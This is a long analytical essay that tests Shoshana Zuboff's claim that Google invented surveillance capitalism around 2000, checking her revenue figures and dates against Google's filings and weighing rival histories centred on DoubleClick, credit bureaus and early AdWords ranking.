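# Shoshana Zuboff's account of how Google invented surveillance capitalism

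## Zuboff's account of Google from 1998 to 2004

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economic order in which companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into behavioral data and sell predictions made from that data. Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, also calls it "a rogue mutation of capitalism" in the definition that opens *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The book covers much more than Google, but its argument starts from the claim that Google invented this order in the early 2000s, when investors were pressing it for profit, by using data left over from searches to target advertising.

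Larry Page and Sergey Brin, two Stanford graduate students, incorporated Google in 1998. By 1999 its search engine was handling seven million requests a day, and two venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins, had invested $25 million. Google had only $220,000 in revenue that year and lost $6.1 million, according to its *Form S-1* (2004), the registration statement for its first sale of shares to the public.

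A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognize the browser later. An advertisement's click-through rate is the share of its appearances that lead to a click. In contextual advertising, a company chooses advertisements based on the user's current search words or page, so a search for golf clubs brings up a seller of golf clubs. In behavioral targeting, it chooses them based on a stored profile of what a person or browser has done before, so someone who searched for golf clubs may see the same seller's advertisement a week later on a page about the weather.

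### From serving users to serving advertisers

Zuboff's chapter *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (2019) begins with the by-products of Google searches, called data exhaust. These included how users phrased and spelled their queries, how long they stayed on a page, which results they clicked, and where they were. At first Google stored this data haphazardly and ignored it. Amit Patel, a young Stanford graduate student interested in data mining, worked through the logs and concluded that they amounted to a "broad sensor of human behavior". Google's engineers then began to use the data to improve the search engine. For instance, when a user retyped a misspelled word, the engine could offer that correction to the next person. Better results brought more searches, which gave the engineers more data to learn from.

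Zuboff calls this arrangement the behavioral value reinvestment cycle, because Google used everything it learned from its users to improve the service it gave them. She considers it a fair balance because Google and its users needed each other. In her view, the users were neither customers, since they paid nothing, nor workers, since they earned no wage. She describes users as the source of a raw material and the later product as a prediction about them, so she also rejects the common saying that the user is the product.

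The cycle gave Google nothing to sell. Apple could improve the iPod and sell more iPods, but Google had no device. Charging for searches might have driven away the users whose searches helped improve the engine, and selling search results would have put a price on pages that Google had copied without paying for them. Advertising was the obvious source of revenue, but the founders disliked it. In the 1998 paper that introduced their search engine, Brin and Page wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google instead earned most of its revenue by licensing its search technology to portals such as Yahoo and Japan's BIGLOBE. It also sold a modest number of advertisements linked to search words, with an advertising team of seven people.

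In April 2000, the market for internet shares collapsed. Google had what many considered the best search engine, but Zuboff argues that the crash still frightened the company because of how venture capital worked. She draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter and his colleague Michel Ferrary, who found that backing from a high-status firm signals to others that a startup is worth dealing with. She argues that a company that lost such backing would have joined the unsuccessful ones. Silicon Valley's investors also wanted large returns quickly, and the crash made their usual exit, a sale to a bigger company, much less likely. Some of Google's backers threatened to withdraw. John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins and Michael Moritz of Sequoia thought the founders were moving too slowly. The journalist Steven Levy, whom Zuboff quotes, wrote that the venture capitalists "were screaming bloody murder".

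Zuboff places the turn in late 2000, when, she argues, Google's founders suspended their own principles by citing an emergency, as a government does when it declares a state of exception. They told the small team behind AdWords, the company's new self-service system for selling text advertisements beside search results, to find ways to make more money. Page wanted Google, rather than advertisers, to choose the keywords, so Google would use its logs and computing power to match advertisements with users. Zuboff calls the data used this way "behavioral surplus," meaning behavioral data beyond what the company needs to improve the service. She sees the new purpose in how Google came to rank advertisements, by both price and predicted clicks, and in a 2003 patent application on user profiles for advertising.

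In Zuboff's account, once advertisers pay by the click, Google's revenue depends on forecasting who will click on what. Because more data improves the forecasts, Google has a reason to keep collecting data beyond what it needs to improve search. Zuboff calls this the extraction imperative. Google still improves its free service, but now also does so to attract the people whose behavior supplies the data. Google can deny selling personal data and still make money from it because it keeps the data and sells advertisers the forecasts.

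Google then extended the method to other companies' websites through AdSense, which placed advertisements there by analyzing the content of their pages. By Zuboff's figures, AdSense was taking in a million dollars a day by 2004 and more than $10 billion a year by 2010. The method next spread to Facebook. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had refused to charge users, and in November 2007 he tried a program called Beacon, which announced people's transactions on partner websites to their Facebook friends. Protests forced him to make it voluntary within weeks. In March 2008 he hired Sheryl Sandberg, who had joined Google in 2001 and led the expansion of its online advertising sales. Zuboff calls her the "Typhoid Mary" of surveillance capitalism because she brought it from Google to Facebook.

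### An invention, on the model of Ford

Zuboff insists that surveillance capitalism was invented. She argues that a particular group of people built it in a particular time and place, and that neither digital technology nor the internet made it inevitable. Her article *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) gives an example of confusing the business practice with the technology. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google since 2001, answered questions about stored search histories by saying that search engines "retain this information for some time". Zuboff replies that companies keep the information for commercial reasons, not because search engines inherently retain it. Much of her politics depends on this distinction, because a legislature can restrict or outlaw a business practice but can do little about a supposed law of technology.

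Zuboff compares Google with Henry Ford to explain how it could have invented surveillance capitalism when most of the parts were old. Before Ford, meatpackers, flour millers, bicycle makers and brewers had developed pieces of mass production, and engineers already knew a good deal about interchangeable parts. The historian David Hounshell, on whom she relies, dates the first moving assembly line to April 1, 1913, in Detroit. Within a year, productivity across the plant had risen by anything from 50 percent to tenfold, and a Model T that cost $825 in 1908 cost $260 in 1924. Most of Google's parts also existed already. Engineers at Netscape, the browser company, had developed the cookie in 1994. Specialists knew about web bugs, tiny and often invisible images that report what a visitor does. Advertising networks such as DoubleClick, which placed advertisements across many websites, already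 followed browsers between them. Regulators had also noticed. The Federal Trade Commission discussed user control over personal data at workshops in 1996 and 1997, and in June 2000 the Clinton administration banned cookies from federal websites. Zuboff reports most of this history herself, and claims that Google was the first to combine the parts into a complete commercial system.

Zuboff also contrasts Google with Ford. Ford lowered the price of cars for the people who bought them, but Google's paying customers are not the people who supply its data, so what benefits one group may not benefit the other. She expects the trade in predictions to spread beyond advertising, as mass production spread beyond cars.

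The comparison with Ford is a good argument that a new combination of old parts can count as an invention. Such a combination can change an economy, so the existence of cookies in 1994 is a poor objection to Zuboff. But the comparison cannot establish that Google made the combination first, which depends on how much other companies had already put together by 2000. The record is also much thinner for Google. Hounshell identifies a day, a plant and workers who sensed at the time that something fundamental had happened, while Zuboff describes a period of about two years and cites no meeting or memorandum in which anyone decided to use the logs for advertising.

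### The revenue figures

Zuboff treats Google's revenue as "definitive evidence" that behavioral surplus was effective. She gives revenue of $86 million for 2001, $347 million for 2002, $1.5 billion for 2003 and $3.5 billion for 2004, a rise of 3,590 percent. Readers can check these figures against Google's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, including its annual report (*10-K*) for 2005.

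| Year | Zuboff's chapter ($ million) | Google, net ($ million) | Google, gross ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 86 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| 2002 | 347 | 347.8 | 439.5 |
| 2003 | 1,500 | 961.9 | 1,465.9 |
| 2004 | 3,500 | – | 3,189.2 |

Google's revenue grew in 2003 by a factor of about 3.3 on a gross basis and 2.8 on a net basis, but it appears to have more than quadrupled in Zuboff's account because her 2002 figure is net and her 2003 figure is gross. Gross revenue includes the share of advertisers' fees that Google passed on to partner websites carrying its advertisements, and net revenue excludes it. Google still reported net figures in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (July 2004) but had switched to gross figures by *Amendment No. 9 to Form S-1* (August 2004). The later filing puts payments to partners at $94.5 million for 2002 and $526.5 million for 2003, enough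 to account for the difference between the net and gross figures.

Zuboff's figure of $3.5 billion for 2004 revenue matches neither basis and looks like a slip. A rise of 3,590 percent from $86.4 million gives $3.19 billion, the gross figure in the annual report, and her article of the same year has $3.2 billion. Her figure of "more than" 400 percent for revenue growth in 2001 is also too high. Revenue rose 352 percent, from $19.1 million to $86.4 million. She may have been thinking of 2001 revenue as about 4.5 times that of 2000.

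Google still grew very quickly, but Zuboff's inference from that growth is weaker. Google attributed its growth in 2002 mainly to more paid clicks and more advertisements on display, and partner sites brought in $629 million of its $1,421 million in advertising revenue for 2003. These totals do not show how much of the growth came from predicting clicks better and how much came from showing advertisements on more pages to more people.

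### Sources and dates

Zuboff relies on secondhand evidence because, she writes, Google's operations are not easily accessible to outside researchers or journalists. General Motors let the management writer Peter Drucker study it from the inside for a 1946 book, and she finds it hard to imagine Google doing the same. She also points to a 2016 lawsuit in which a product manager alleged that the company expected employees to identify colleagues who broke its confidentiality rules. Her sources include Levy's *In the Plex*, the memoir *I'm Feeling Lucky* by the former Google executive Douglas Edwards, the work of the journalists John Battelle and Ken Auletta, press reports, patents, and scholarly articles by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. For Google's shift in 2000, she cites no interview of her own with anyone inside the company and no internal archive. In her article, she says that many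 of the facts "are well known" and that they lacked a theory.

Zuboff's history relies on her reading of other people's words, which is a legitimate method, but in places she reads a good deal into them. Her main witness for the crisis is Moritz, who recalled that Google began by selling licenses, that cash was going out "at a feral rate", and that the founders then took over and improved the ranked advertisements of a rival called Overture. Zuboff presents this as Moritz crediting the discovery of behavioral surplus, but in the passage she quotes, he mentions neither data nor users. His account is good evidence that money was short and that Google changed its business, but it doesn't show what Google did with its logs. Elsewhere she notes that Schmidt shared an office with Patel for some months in 2001. She concedes that nobody knows what Schmidt learned there about the predictive power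 of the data, but then writes that there is "no doubt" that a deeper grasp of it shaped Google's response.

Zuboff dates two events a year late. She writes that a quiz-show question about the television character Carol Brady set off a burst of searches in April 2002, a month after the founders hired Schmidt. The New York Times article *Postcards From Planet Google* (Lee, 2002) dates the searches to April 22, 2001. Google (2001) announced Schmidt as chairman on March 26, 2001, and both its press release *Company Founders Take on New Roles in Key Management Positions* (2001) and *Google Picks a Seasoned Exec* (Cox, 2001) date his appointment as chief executive to August 6 of that year. Zuboff is right that the searches came about a month after Schmidt's hiring, but because they took place in 2001, they don't support her description of 2002 as the "watershed year".

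Zuboff also makes a slip in the opposite direction when she uses a question from the New York Times, "Can Google create a business model even remotely as good as its technology?", to show that analysts doubted Google before the crash. The question comes from an article of April 8, 2002, which the Deseret News reprinted as *Google's toughest search is for a business model*. The same article describes the surging traffic and the thousand résumés a day as features of Google in 2001 and 2002, but Zuboff places them amid the panic of 2000. In her own article, she dates the bust itself to 2001.

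The date of Google's first advertisements matters most to the claim that investors' pressure caused the change. Google's *Form S-1* records that the company began selling them in the first quarter of 2000, before the April crash. Its sales staff offered companies text advertisements matched to search queries, at a price that depended on how often they appeared. AdWords followed in the fourth quarter. Zuboff mentions these early sales, but they mean that the founders had already set aside their objection to advertising when the panic began. Page said in a May 2002 talk, *How Does Google Actually Make Money?*, published by Stanford eCorner, that search advertising had been in the original business plan shown to venture capitalists. He was speaking after it had succeeded, and joked that the match with the plan was probably an accident. In *Google Wants to Dominate Madison Avenue, Too*, Hansell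 (2005) says more modestly that the founders had offered advertising to investors as "a handy safety net", which fits better with a team of seven.

The pressure from investors is easy to believe, since Google lost $14.7 million in 2000 and ended the year with $19.1 million in cash, enough to cover little more than another year of losses at that rate. But the crisis was short. Google made a profit of $7 million in 2001, and that September its board, including its venture capitalists, told a surprised Schmidt that a sale of shares should wait. Google introduced pay-per-click pricing only in the first quarter of 2002, so the ranking formula that Zuboff treats as pivotal, which multiplies the price per click by the chance of a click, came after the first profit. So did the 2003 patent application. Investors' alarm can explain why Google took up advertising in earnest in late 2000, but Zuboff's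 extraction imperative, or ordinary competition, better explains what the company did with behavioral data after the alarm had passed.

Google competed with Overture, which ranked advertisers by what they bid. The reprinted Times article put Overture's expected revenue for the first quarter of 2002 at $126 million, part of which Overture shared with the portals that carried its listings. Google's net revenue for the same quarter was $41.9 million. A search company could evidently earn a great deal by selling ad positions to the highest bidder. This supports Zuboff's claim that Google had a choice, but counts against her suggestion that the company might not have survived without behavioral surplus.

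## Historians who place the origin elsewhere

The fullest rival history, Matthew Crain's *Profit over Privacy* (2021), treats Google as a latecomer to what Crain calls surveillance advertising, which depends on continuously collecting data about consumers. Crain, a media historian, argues that marketers, technology start-ups, investors and politicians built it together in the 1990s because they all wanted to turn the new World Wide Web into a business as quickly as possible. He agrees with Zuboff that nothing in the technology made this inevitable, but disagrees with her about who built it and when.

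Crain points to two decisions by the US government. From the late 1980s, federal officials worked with companies on a policy that left the internet's development to private business and set no rules for collecting data about consumers. At the end of the 1990s, advocacy groups pressed Congress to reverse that policy on privacy, but Congress and the White House put the growth of online commerce first.

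DoubleClick, the leading advertising network, made the most of this freedom. It first placed targeted banners for website publishers and later sold its services to advertisers as well. Its managers wanted to use consumer data to link each advertisement to an eventual sale. Crain describes such a profile as combining a person's internet address, browsing history and department store purchases.

In Crain's account, Google began as DoubleClick's opposite. It chose ads by the words people searched for, so it had little reason to build profiles. Its advertisers bid against each other and paid only for clicks, while DoubleClick charged each time a banner appeared. Search advertising soon took more than 40 percent of spending on web advertising, and targeted banners fell from over half to about 30 percent. Crain concludes that Google had proved web advertising could thrive without surveillance.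 He extends Google's innocent period, which Zuboff ends in late 2000, to about 2007.

### How Google came to buy DoubleClick

Google went public in 2004, when almost all of its revenue came from search advertising. American marketers spent nearly $10 billion on internet advertising that year, about as much as on magazines, but the share going to search had stopped rising. A securities analyst whom Crain quotes called the company "a one-trick pony" and said it needed more of the market for display advertising, which includes banners.

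Google first tried to grow without profiles. It added some graphics to the text advertisements it placed through AdSense, arranged for AOL's sales staff to sell banners on the same sites, and bought YouTube in 2006. Crain judges that these efforts brought in too little to sustain the growth shareholders expected. Meanwhile, Yahoo and Microsoft had announced a push into targeted advertising, and social networks had begun to collect information about people's interests and friends.

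In the crash, two-thirds of DoubleClick's clients went bankrupt or cut their advertising budgets. Yet the company delivered more targeted banners in both 2001 and 2002 than in any year before the crash, and it made its first profit. In 2005 a private equity firm bought it for $1.1 billion, about a tenth of its value at the height of the boom. When the owners put it up for sale in early 2007, Google outbid Microsoft and Yahoo with an offer of $3.1 billion, including an estimated premium of $1 billion. Google's leaders justified the price partly by the need to keep DoubleClick away from competitors.

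Within four months, Microsoft, AOL, Yahoo and the advertising group WPP had each announced purchases of similar companies. Microsoft paid $6 billion for one of them, aQuantive. Google completed its purchase on March 11, 2008, and exactly a year later announced advertising based on stored profiles of users' interests. Until 2012, according to Crain, Google kept much of the data from its services separate. It then announced that it would track people across all of them.

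If Crain is right, investors did push Google into surveillance, but several years after the crisis Zuboff describes, and Google responded by buying a practice that another company had spent a decade developing. The shareholders of 2004 wanted Google to keep growing fast, whereas the venture capitalists of 2000 had wanted it to start making a profit.

Crain also reverses the direction of influence between Google and Facebook. In Zuboff's account, Sheryl Sandberg took the method from Google to Facebook in March 2008, the month Google completed its purchase of DoubleClick. Crain argues that Facebook's ability to gather personal information forced Google to acquire something comparable. This argument is weak for 2007, because Facebook did not introduce its Beacon program until that November, months after Google had agreed to buy DoubleClick. Microsoft and Yahoo, which also bid for DoubleClick,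 are more convincing as the competitors Google feared.

His evidence for pressure from Wall Street is weaker than his evidence for competition. He quotes an analyst and describes a general trap in which public companies must keep growing, but Google's shareholders had little formal power over the company. Zuboff argues that Google's founders designed its share structure to deny investors a say in decisions, a point the historian Keith Breckenridge repeats in *Capitalism without Surveillance?* (2020), his review of her book. Shareholders could lower the share price by selling, which matters to a company that pays employees partly in shares, but they could not threaten Google's survival as the venture capitalists could in 2000. The bidding war would have given Google a reason to buy DoubleClick even if its shareholders had been content.

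### Whether Google was first

Zuboff knows about DoubleClick and the other precursors, but she argues that Google was the first to combine the existing parts into a working whole, as Ford did. In her 2019 article, she says that surveillance capitalism was "invented at Google and elaborated at Facebook". Her claim holds only if DoubleClick had not already combined the same parts.

This can be tested against Zuboff's definition of surveillance capitalism, which involves free raw material and the sale of predictions. DoubleClick recorded what people did across many websites, paid them nothing for it, and sold advertisers banners aimed at browsers whose records suggested an interest. It served only other businesses and had no search engine or other public service that the data could have improved, so by Zuboff's definition almost all the consumer data it gathered for targeting was behavioral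 surplus from the start. In 2001 the New York Times, in a passage that Crain quotes, credited DoubleClick's business model with creating a web where people's "transactions, movements and even desires could be sorted, mined and sold".

DoubleClick charged each time a banner appeared, so it was paid whether or not anyone clicked, and the advertiser bore the cost of a bad prediction. Once Google charged by the click and ranked advertisements by price and expected clicks, it lost money when its own predictions were wrong. Overture also charged by the click but ranked advertisers by their bids alone. Zuboff can therefore defend a narrower claim, that Google was the first of these companies to make its own income depend on forecasting behavior.

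That was an important invention, and it helps explain why Google overtook DoubleClick. But a company can forecast clicks from the search words and how often people have clicked on an advertisement before, without knowing anything about the searcher. DoubleClick's example makes it hard to maintain the broader claim that Google was the first to turn records of people's behavior into a product for advertisers. Commercial success doesn't settle the matter in Google's favor either, because the two companies made their first profits at about the same time.

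Breckenridge, who works at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, compares Zuboff's book unfavorably with Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which assembled new evidence in every chapter. He writes that Zuboff relies on "well-known journalist accounts, loose associations" and constant repetition of claims that remain speculative at the end. This is a fair description of her sources on Google, but Crain's chapter on the company also draws on the journalist Ken Auletta, the business press and Google's public statements.

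Despite this criticism, Breckenridge accepts Zuboff's account of late 2000. He writes that she "shows" how Google turned to its users' search histories, "in panic, and by accident", as investment dried up in the dot-com crisis. He also credits the book with many compelling and original insights, and calls Zuboff one of the most influential scholars of her generation. He is persuaded by her argument that Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, was the intellectual source of its business model. Yet by Breckenridge's own dates, Varian began working with Google in about 2002, and the articles in which he set out the principles Zuboff discusses appeared in 2010 and 2014, so he may have explained and refined the model but can't have inspired a decision made in 2000.

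### Surveillance before the web

Breckenridge's main historical objection concerns credit. American department stores ran retail credit systems in the 1860s, and credit bureaus began using computers in the 1960s. The bureaus recorded how people borrowed and repaid, and sold the resulting scores to lenders, landlords and employers. He calls this a system of behavioral surplus value that was everywhere long before Google, and complains that Zuboff ignores both the bureaus and the data brokers who have traded in profiles for decades.

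He then uses the example to challenge her comparison with Ford. In the 1920s Americans increasingly bought cars on credit, and lenders shared reports on who had repaid or defaulted, which spread credit surveillance through the economy. Henry Ford resisted selling on credit for most of that decade, but by 1928 his company was offering loans through a specialist lender. The mass production that Zuboff presents as a fairer bargain thus came to depend on watching customers. This is a better objection than a list of old advertising techniques, because credit bureaus already sold predictions about individuals to third parties. Zuboff could still reply that a search log covers almost anything a person is curious about, not just their debts.

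Kenneth Lipartito, a historian who edited *Surveillance Capitalism in America* with Josh Lauer, faults Zuboff for insisting on a radical break with the past. In a draft paper, *Surveillance Capitalism: The Broken Icon of Shoshana Zuboff* (2021), he writes that employers have used surveillance tools on workers, free and enslaved, for centuries. Critics were already condemning credit reporting as spying in the mid-19th century, and corporate marketing departments have studied the buying public for more than a hundred years.

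The term "surveillance capitalism" has a disputed history. The sociologist John Bellamy Foster and the communication scholar Robert McChesney published *Surveillance Capitalism* (2014) in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, whose editors wrote in June 2018 that the term "was coined in MR". In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), an essay for The Baffler, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov writes that Zuboff first used the term also in 2014, and he calls the earlier use "a minor genealogical inconvenience" for her.

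Foster and McChesney also trace surveillance capitalism to a different origin, the end of the Second World War, when American industry could produce more than it could sell. Business and government found outlets for the surplus in marketing and military spending and, after the crisis of the 1970s, in finance. All three required surveillance. Marketers studied shoppers, the army and the intelligence agencies watched dissidents, and lenders kept records on households. Neil McElroy's career connected marketing with the military. He was president of Procter & Gamble before becoming secretary of defense in 1957, and he proposed the research agency that later created ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Foster and McChesney quote intelligence sources who said the army used ARPANET in about January 1972 to send its files on American civilians to the National Security Agency.

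Foster and McChesney's most relevant evidence for dating the origin comes from Michael Dawson's book *The Consumer Trap*, which reported that by 2000 nearly all major American corporations were building huge databases and had links to data-mining companies. So mining customer data for marketing was already common in the year when, by Zuboff's account, Google discovered its value. The rest of their history explains why personal data was in such demand, but it is less helpful on Google, which they treat as one of several internet monopolies.

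Morozov thinks Zuboff has mistaken ordinary capitalism for something new. According to a Spanish summary of his essay by cristobalrn (2021), he proposes a simpler theory that technology companies, like all companies, seek long-term profits by outgrowing competitors, pushing costs onto others and using political power, and collect data where it helps. Uber, for example, lost billions of dollars a year trying to defeat its competitors, which makes little sense if its main purpose was to gather data. He also considers Zuboff's date for the discovery of behavioral surplus arbitrary. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had discussed the feedback loops behind personalized advertising since the 1940s. He argues that starting the story with Google leaves out the Cold War and the American dominance of telecommunications that made its business possible.

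The theory fits so many companies that it cannot date the origin of surveillance capitalism. Google wanted profits in 1999, 2002 and 2008, but it treated its data differently in each of those years. Explaining those changes requires knowing what alternatives Google had and what its competitors were doing, and Crain's history is most useful for this. Morozov's point about method is stronger. In cristobalrn's summary, he objects that Zuboff draws her main conclusions from what technology executives say, and that this method tends to find novelty where there is none. Executives have good reason to present an old practice as their own discovery.

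The legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq take a position between Zuboff and these critics. In *Economies of Surveillance* (2020), they call her account "in some regards groundbreaking" but question whether surveillance capitalism broke radically with what came before, and they prefer the term "surveillance economies".

Zuboff's earlier work helps explain why she looks for a break with the past and an inventor. In *The Support Economy* (2002), she and her husband, James Maxmin, predicted that a new kind of capitalism would soon replace that of the large managerial corporation. Rob Lucas, writing in *New Left Review*, describes the book's version of history as a line of great entrepreneurs, from the potter Josiah Wedgwood to Henry Ford, who each saw what consumers wanted and founded a new way of doing business. The prediction implied that another such founder would soon appear.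 Lipartito points out that Zuboff and Maxmin even recommended a digital platform that would capture all of a person's relevant transactions so that companies could serve that person better. In his reading, Zuboff regards surveillance capitalism as a perversion because it took the place of the benevolent system she had expected. Her account of Google may still be true, but because it gives Google's founders the role her earlier theory expected a new Ford to play, her evidence for a single moment of invention needs particularly careful checking.

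### Zuboff's restatement of 2022

Three years after the book, Zuboff (2022) put governments at the center of the story in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* She begins by writing that surveillance capitalism "is what happened when US democracy stood down". She argues that from the mid-1990s the liberal democracies failed to work out how a digital society could serve democratic values, and a few companies filled the void. She calls the absence of law the "keystone" of surveillance capitalism's existence. She now divides its development into four stages. Companies first turned human behavior into a commodity, then concentrated the knowledge computed from it, then learned to influence behavior at a distance, and finally came to dominate whole systems that governments depend on.

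This brings her closer to Crain, since both now begin in the 1990s with a lack of regulation, but they still differ on how it came about. Zuboff describes a failure and a void, though she also accuses the democracies of collusion. Crain describes officials who worked with companies for years to produce a policy that suited the companies, and who kept to it when privacy groups objected. His version better explains why DoubleClick could build its system openly while regulators watched.

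Security policy is the other political part of her explanation. As Lipartito summarizes her book, the dot-com crash coincided with the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the US government took much more interest in what private companies could do for its intelligence agencies, and few legal obstacles remained. Morozov replies, in cristobalrn's summary, that this may explain why surveillance capitalism prospered but not why it defeated the alternative Zuboff prefers, since Apple, her leading example of that alternative, also benefited from defense spending. The attacks also came almost a year after the turn that Zuboff places at Google, and after Congress and the White House had, by Crain's account, already chosen commerce over privacy. The attacks can therefore help explain why no law stopped the practice afterwards, but not how it began.

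## Whether early AdWords used personal profiles or search words

Zuboff and Crain disagree about whether Google used personal profiles to choose advertisements in its first years of selling them. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, Zuboff writes that Google stopped linking advertisements to the words in a search, and that instead "a particular ad would be 'targeted' to a particular individual". Crain argues in *Profit over Privacy* that Google matched advertisements to the search words, so there was "little point in capturing user data for ad-targeting purposes". On Zuboff's account, two people who typed the same words at the same moment could have seen different advertisements because Google knew different things about their pasts, whereas on Crain's they would have seen the same ones.

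Zuboff's chapter gives both answers. Just before the sentence about individuals, she says that Google used its data to match advertisements with queries. Two pages later, she says that in AdWords a search containing an advertiser's keyword brought up that advertiser's text, which is contextual advertising, as Crain says.

### How AdWords chose and ordered advertisements

Google launched AdWords in October 2000 with a press release offering "individualized and affordable keyword advertising", as quoted by History of Information. An advertiser wrote a short text, listed the search words that should bring it up and paid by credit card. Levy's *In the Plex* gives the example of a small business called Lively Lobsters, whose advertisement appeared when someone typed "Live Lobsters". The top place beside the search results cost $15 per thousand showings, the second $12 and the third $10. Google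 gave priority to the advertisements that people clicked most often, so advertisers could not simply buy the top place, and some had good reason to click on their own advertisements.

Google's rival Overture, known as GoTo until 2001, auctioned places in its search results, and advertisers paid their full bid for each click. Eric Veach, the Google engineer who designed the next version of AdWords, thought this encouraged pointless maneuvering. An advertiser who bid 50 cents when the next bid was 40 paid nine cents more than necessary and would bid less next time. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* tracks the bids for one Overture keyword on July 18, 2002, and describes a "sawtooth" pattern, in which automatic bidding programs gradually pushed the price up until it suddenly fell.

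On February 20, 2002, Google announced AdWords Select, which adopted Overture's auction and pay-per-click pricing but ranked advertisements by a "combination" of price and click-through rate (Google, 2002). According to *Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009), the search engine multiplies each bid by the predicted click-through rate and ranks the advertisements by the result, highest first. Each advertiser then pays, per click, the minimum needed to keep its position.

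Suppose advertiser A bids $1.00 and 1 percent of people who see its ad click on it, while advertiser B bids $0.50 and 3 percent click.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Click-through rate | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Yield at full bid | Place at Overture | Place at Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 1% | 10 | $10 | First | Second |
| B | $0.50 | 3% | 30 | $15 | Second | First |

Overture ranks advertiser A first because A bids more, while Google ranks advertiser B first because B is likely to bring in more money. Under Varian's pricing rule, B pays about 33 cents a click, because 33 cents at B's 3 percent click rate yields as much as A's dollar at 1 percent.

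This ranking does not depend on who is searching. To target individuals, as Zuboff describes, Google would need a separate click-through rate for each searcher. If a stored profile showed that one person had a 4 percent chance of clicking on A, then A would yield $40 per thousand showings to that person. Google would then put A first for that person and B first for everyone else.

Accounts from 2002 differ slightly on how AdWords ranked advertisements. ClickZ's *Google's Overtures at Overture's Advertisers* also describes a combination of price and click-through rate, and warns advertisers that this makes their position hard to predict. According to Internet News' *Google Edges Closer to Overture Formula*, the highest bidders got the first three places and clicks decided the order among them. It is therefore less certain that Google multiplied price by click-through rate in the first months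 than in later years, but neither account describes a ranking that used a searcher's history. Google's announcement said advertisers could choose countries or languages, and listed no other way to select who would see an advertisement.

Levy illustrates the difference between the two kinds of targeting with three advertisers who bid for the words "hand lotion". The highest bidder, Ted, runs a travel site and wants to reach the kind of person who buys hand lotion. Google ranks his ad low because people looking for lotion rarely click on travel ads. DoubleClick sold audiences of the kind Ted wanted, but AdWords penalized him for trying to reach one through an unrelated search.

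Google's sales material fits this account. When it brought the system to Britain in September 2002, Google (2002) called the advertisements "closely targeted by keyword". That December, Google (2002) promised advertisers "keyword targeting that eliminates waste and increases relevance". Sales material cannot rule out a hidden use of profiles, particularly at a company that kept its methods from competitors. But Levy, who interviewed Veach, writes that in the early version, the quality score that Google combined with an advertisement's bid depended only on Google's estimate of the click-through rate. Zuboff writes that the score also drew on analyses of behavioral surplus, but she does not say which data those analyses used. Levy had Google's cooperation, so he is not fully independent, but his account is more specific than Zuboff's and agrees with what the trade press reported in 2002.

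### The remarks behind Zuboff's claim

Zuboff cites Larry Page's wish for Google to choose advertisers' keywords. Her source is Levy's book, where Page is talking about convenience. He wanted advertisers to enter a credit card number, point Google to their website and leave the rest to the company. Levy adds that many advertisers want a say in their keywords.

Google did not build AdWords the way Page wanted. An early trade article in Dr. Dobb's, which drew on an interview with the AdWords manager Salar Kamangar, says that advertisers specified their keywords online. They still entered their own keywords and bids according to Varian's December 2008 description. Even if Google had chosen the keywords, it could have done so from the advertiser's website, without any information about the person searching.

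Zuboff's best-known example is the surge of searches for "Carol Brady's maiden name". Google's logs team found that the searches came in five bursts, each starting at 48 minutes past the hour. The team worked out that viewers of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* had looked up the answer as the program aired in each time zone, ending with Hawaii. Sergey Brin compared the data to "a moment-by-moment barometer".

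The episode shows how much Google could learn from its logs, but the team learned about a crowd and needed only the words and times of the searches. Amit Patel said that nobody could interpret the pattern without knowing "what else is going on in the world". The correct date, April 2001, would support Zuboff's account better than the date she gives, which is two months after Google announced the new ranking. But Google had already been ranking advertisements by clicks since October 2000.

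Zuboff also quotes an executive from Douglas Edwards's memoir, who said that the click-through rate "needed to be a predictive thing" and that this required "all the information we had about the query right then". That information might have included the searcher's location or language as well as the search words. But the phrase would be an odd way to describe a stored history of someone's earlier searches, so it supports Crain's account better than Zuboff's.

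Michael Moritz's remark about improving on Overture doesn't support Zuboff's claim either, because the ranking formula explains that improvement without personal profiles. Eric Schmidt says in the Shorenstein Center's *Google, The Second Coming*, an oral history of journalism and technology, that the advertisements are "targeted to what you were looking for" and that this has changed little since 2001. He was simplifying, because Google was also selling advertisements based on profiles by the time he said this, but his remark suggests that search words remained the center of the business.

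### The 2003 patent and the 2009 announcement

Zuboff has much better evidence for individual profiles in a patent application that Google filed on December 31, 2003. The application, *Generating User Information for Use in Targeted Advertising* (2005), describes ways to find particularly relevant advertisements for a search or a request for a web page. It defines user profile information broadly, as any information about a user or a group of users. Users might supply this information themselves, or a third party might supply it with permission. Google could also infer it from what users did, including the websites they visited and the advertisements they had seen, clicked on or bought from.

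The inventors propose two main ways to fill gaps in a profile. Google could train a program to predict a missing attribute, such as a person's age, from other information. It could also build a graph connecting users with the searches they make and the pages they view, then use what it knows about some people to guess missing details about others. For example, if many visitors to a group of websites had given their age as over 45, Google might assume that a new visitor who had given no age was also over 45. An advertiser could then show an advertisement for prostate cancer screening only to profiles marked as male and 45 or older.

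This is behavioral targeting, and Zuboff is right to find it significant that the inventors planned for users who had chosen not to provide information. A related application from June 2003 strengthens her case. *Serving advertisements using user request information and user information* (Bharat, Lawrence and colleagues, 2013) describes scoring advertisements using both the search and what Google knows about the user. So Google's engineers were working on personal profiles for advertising within about 16 months of announcing AdWords Select.

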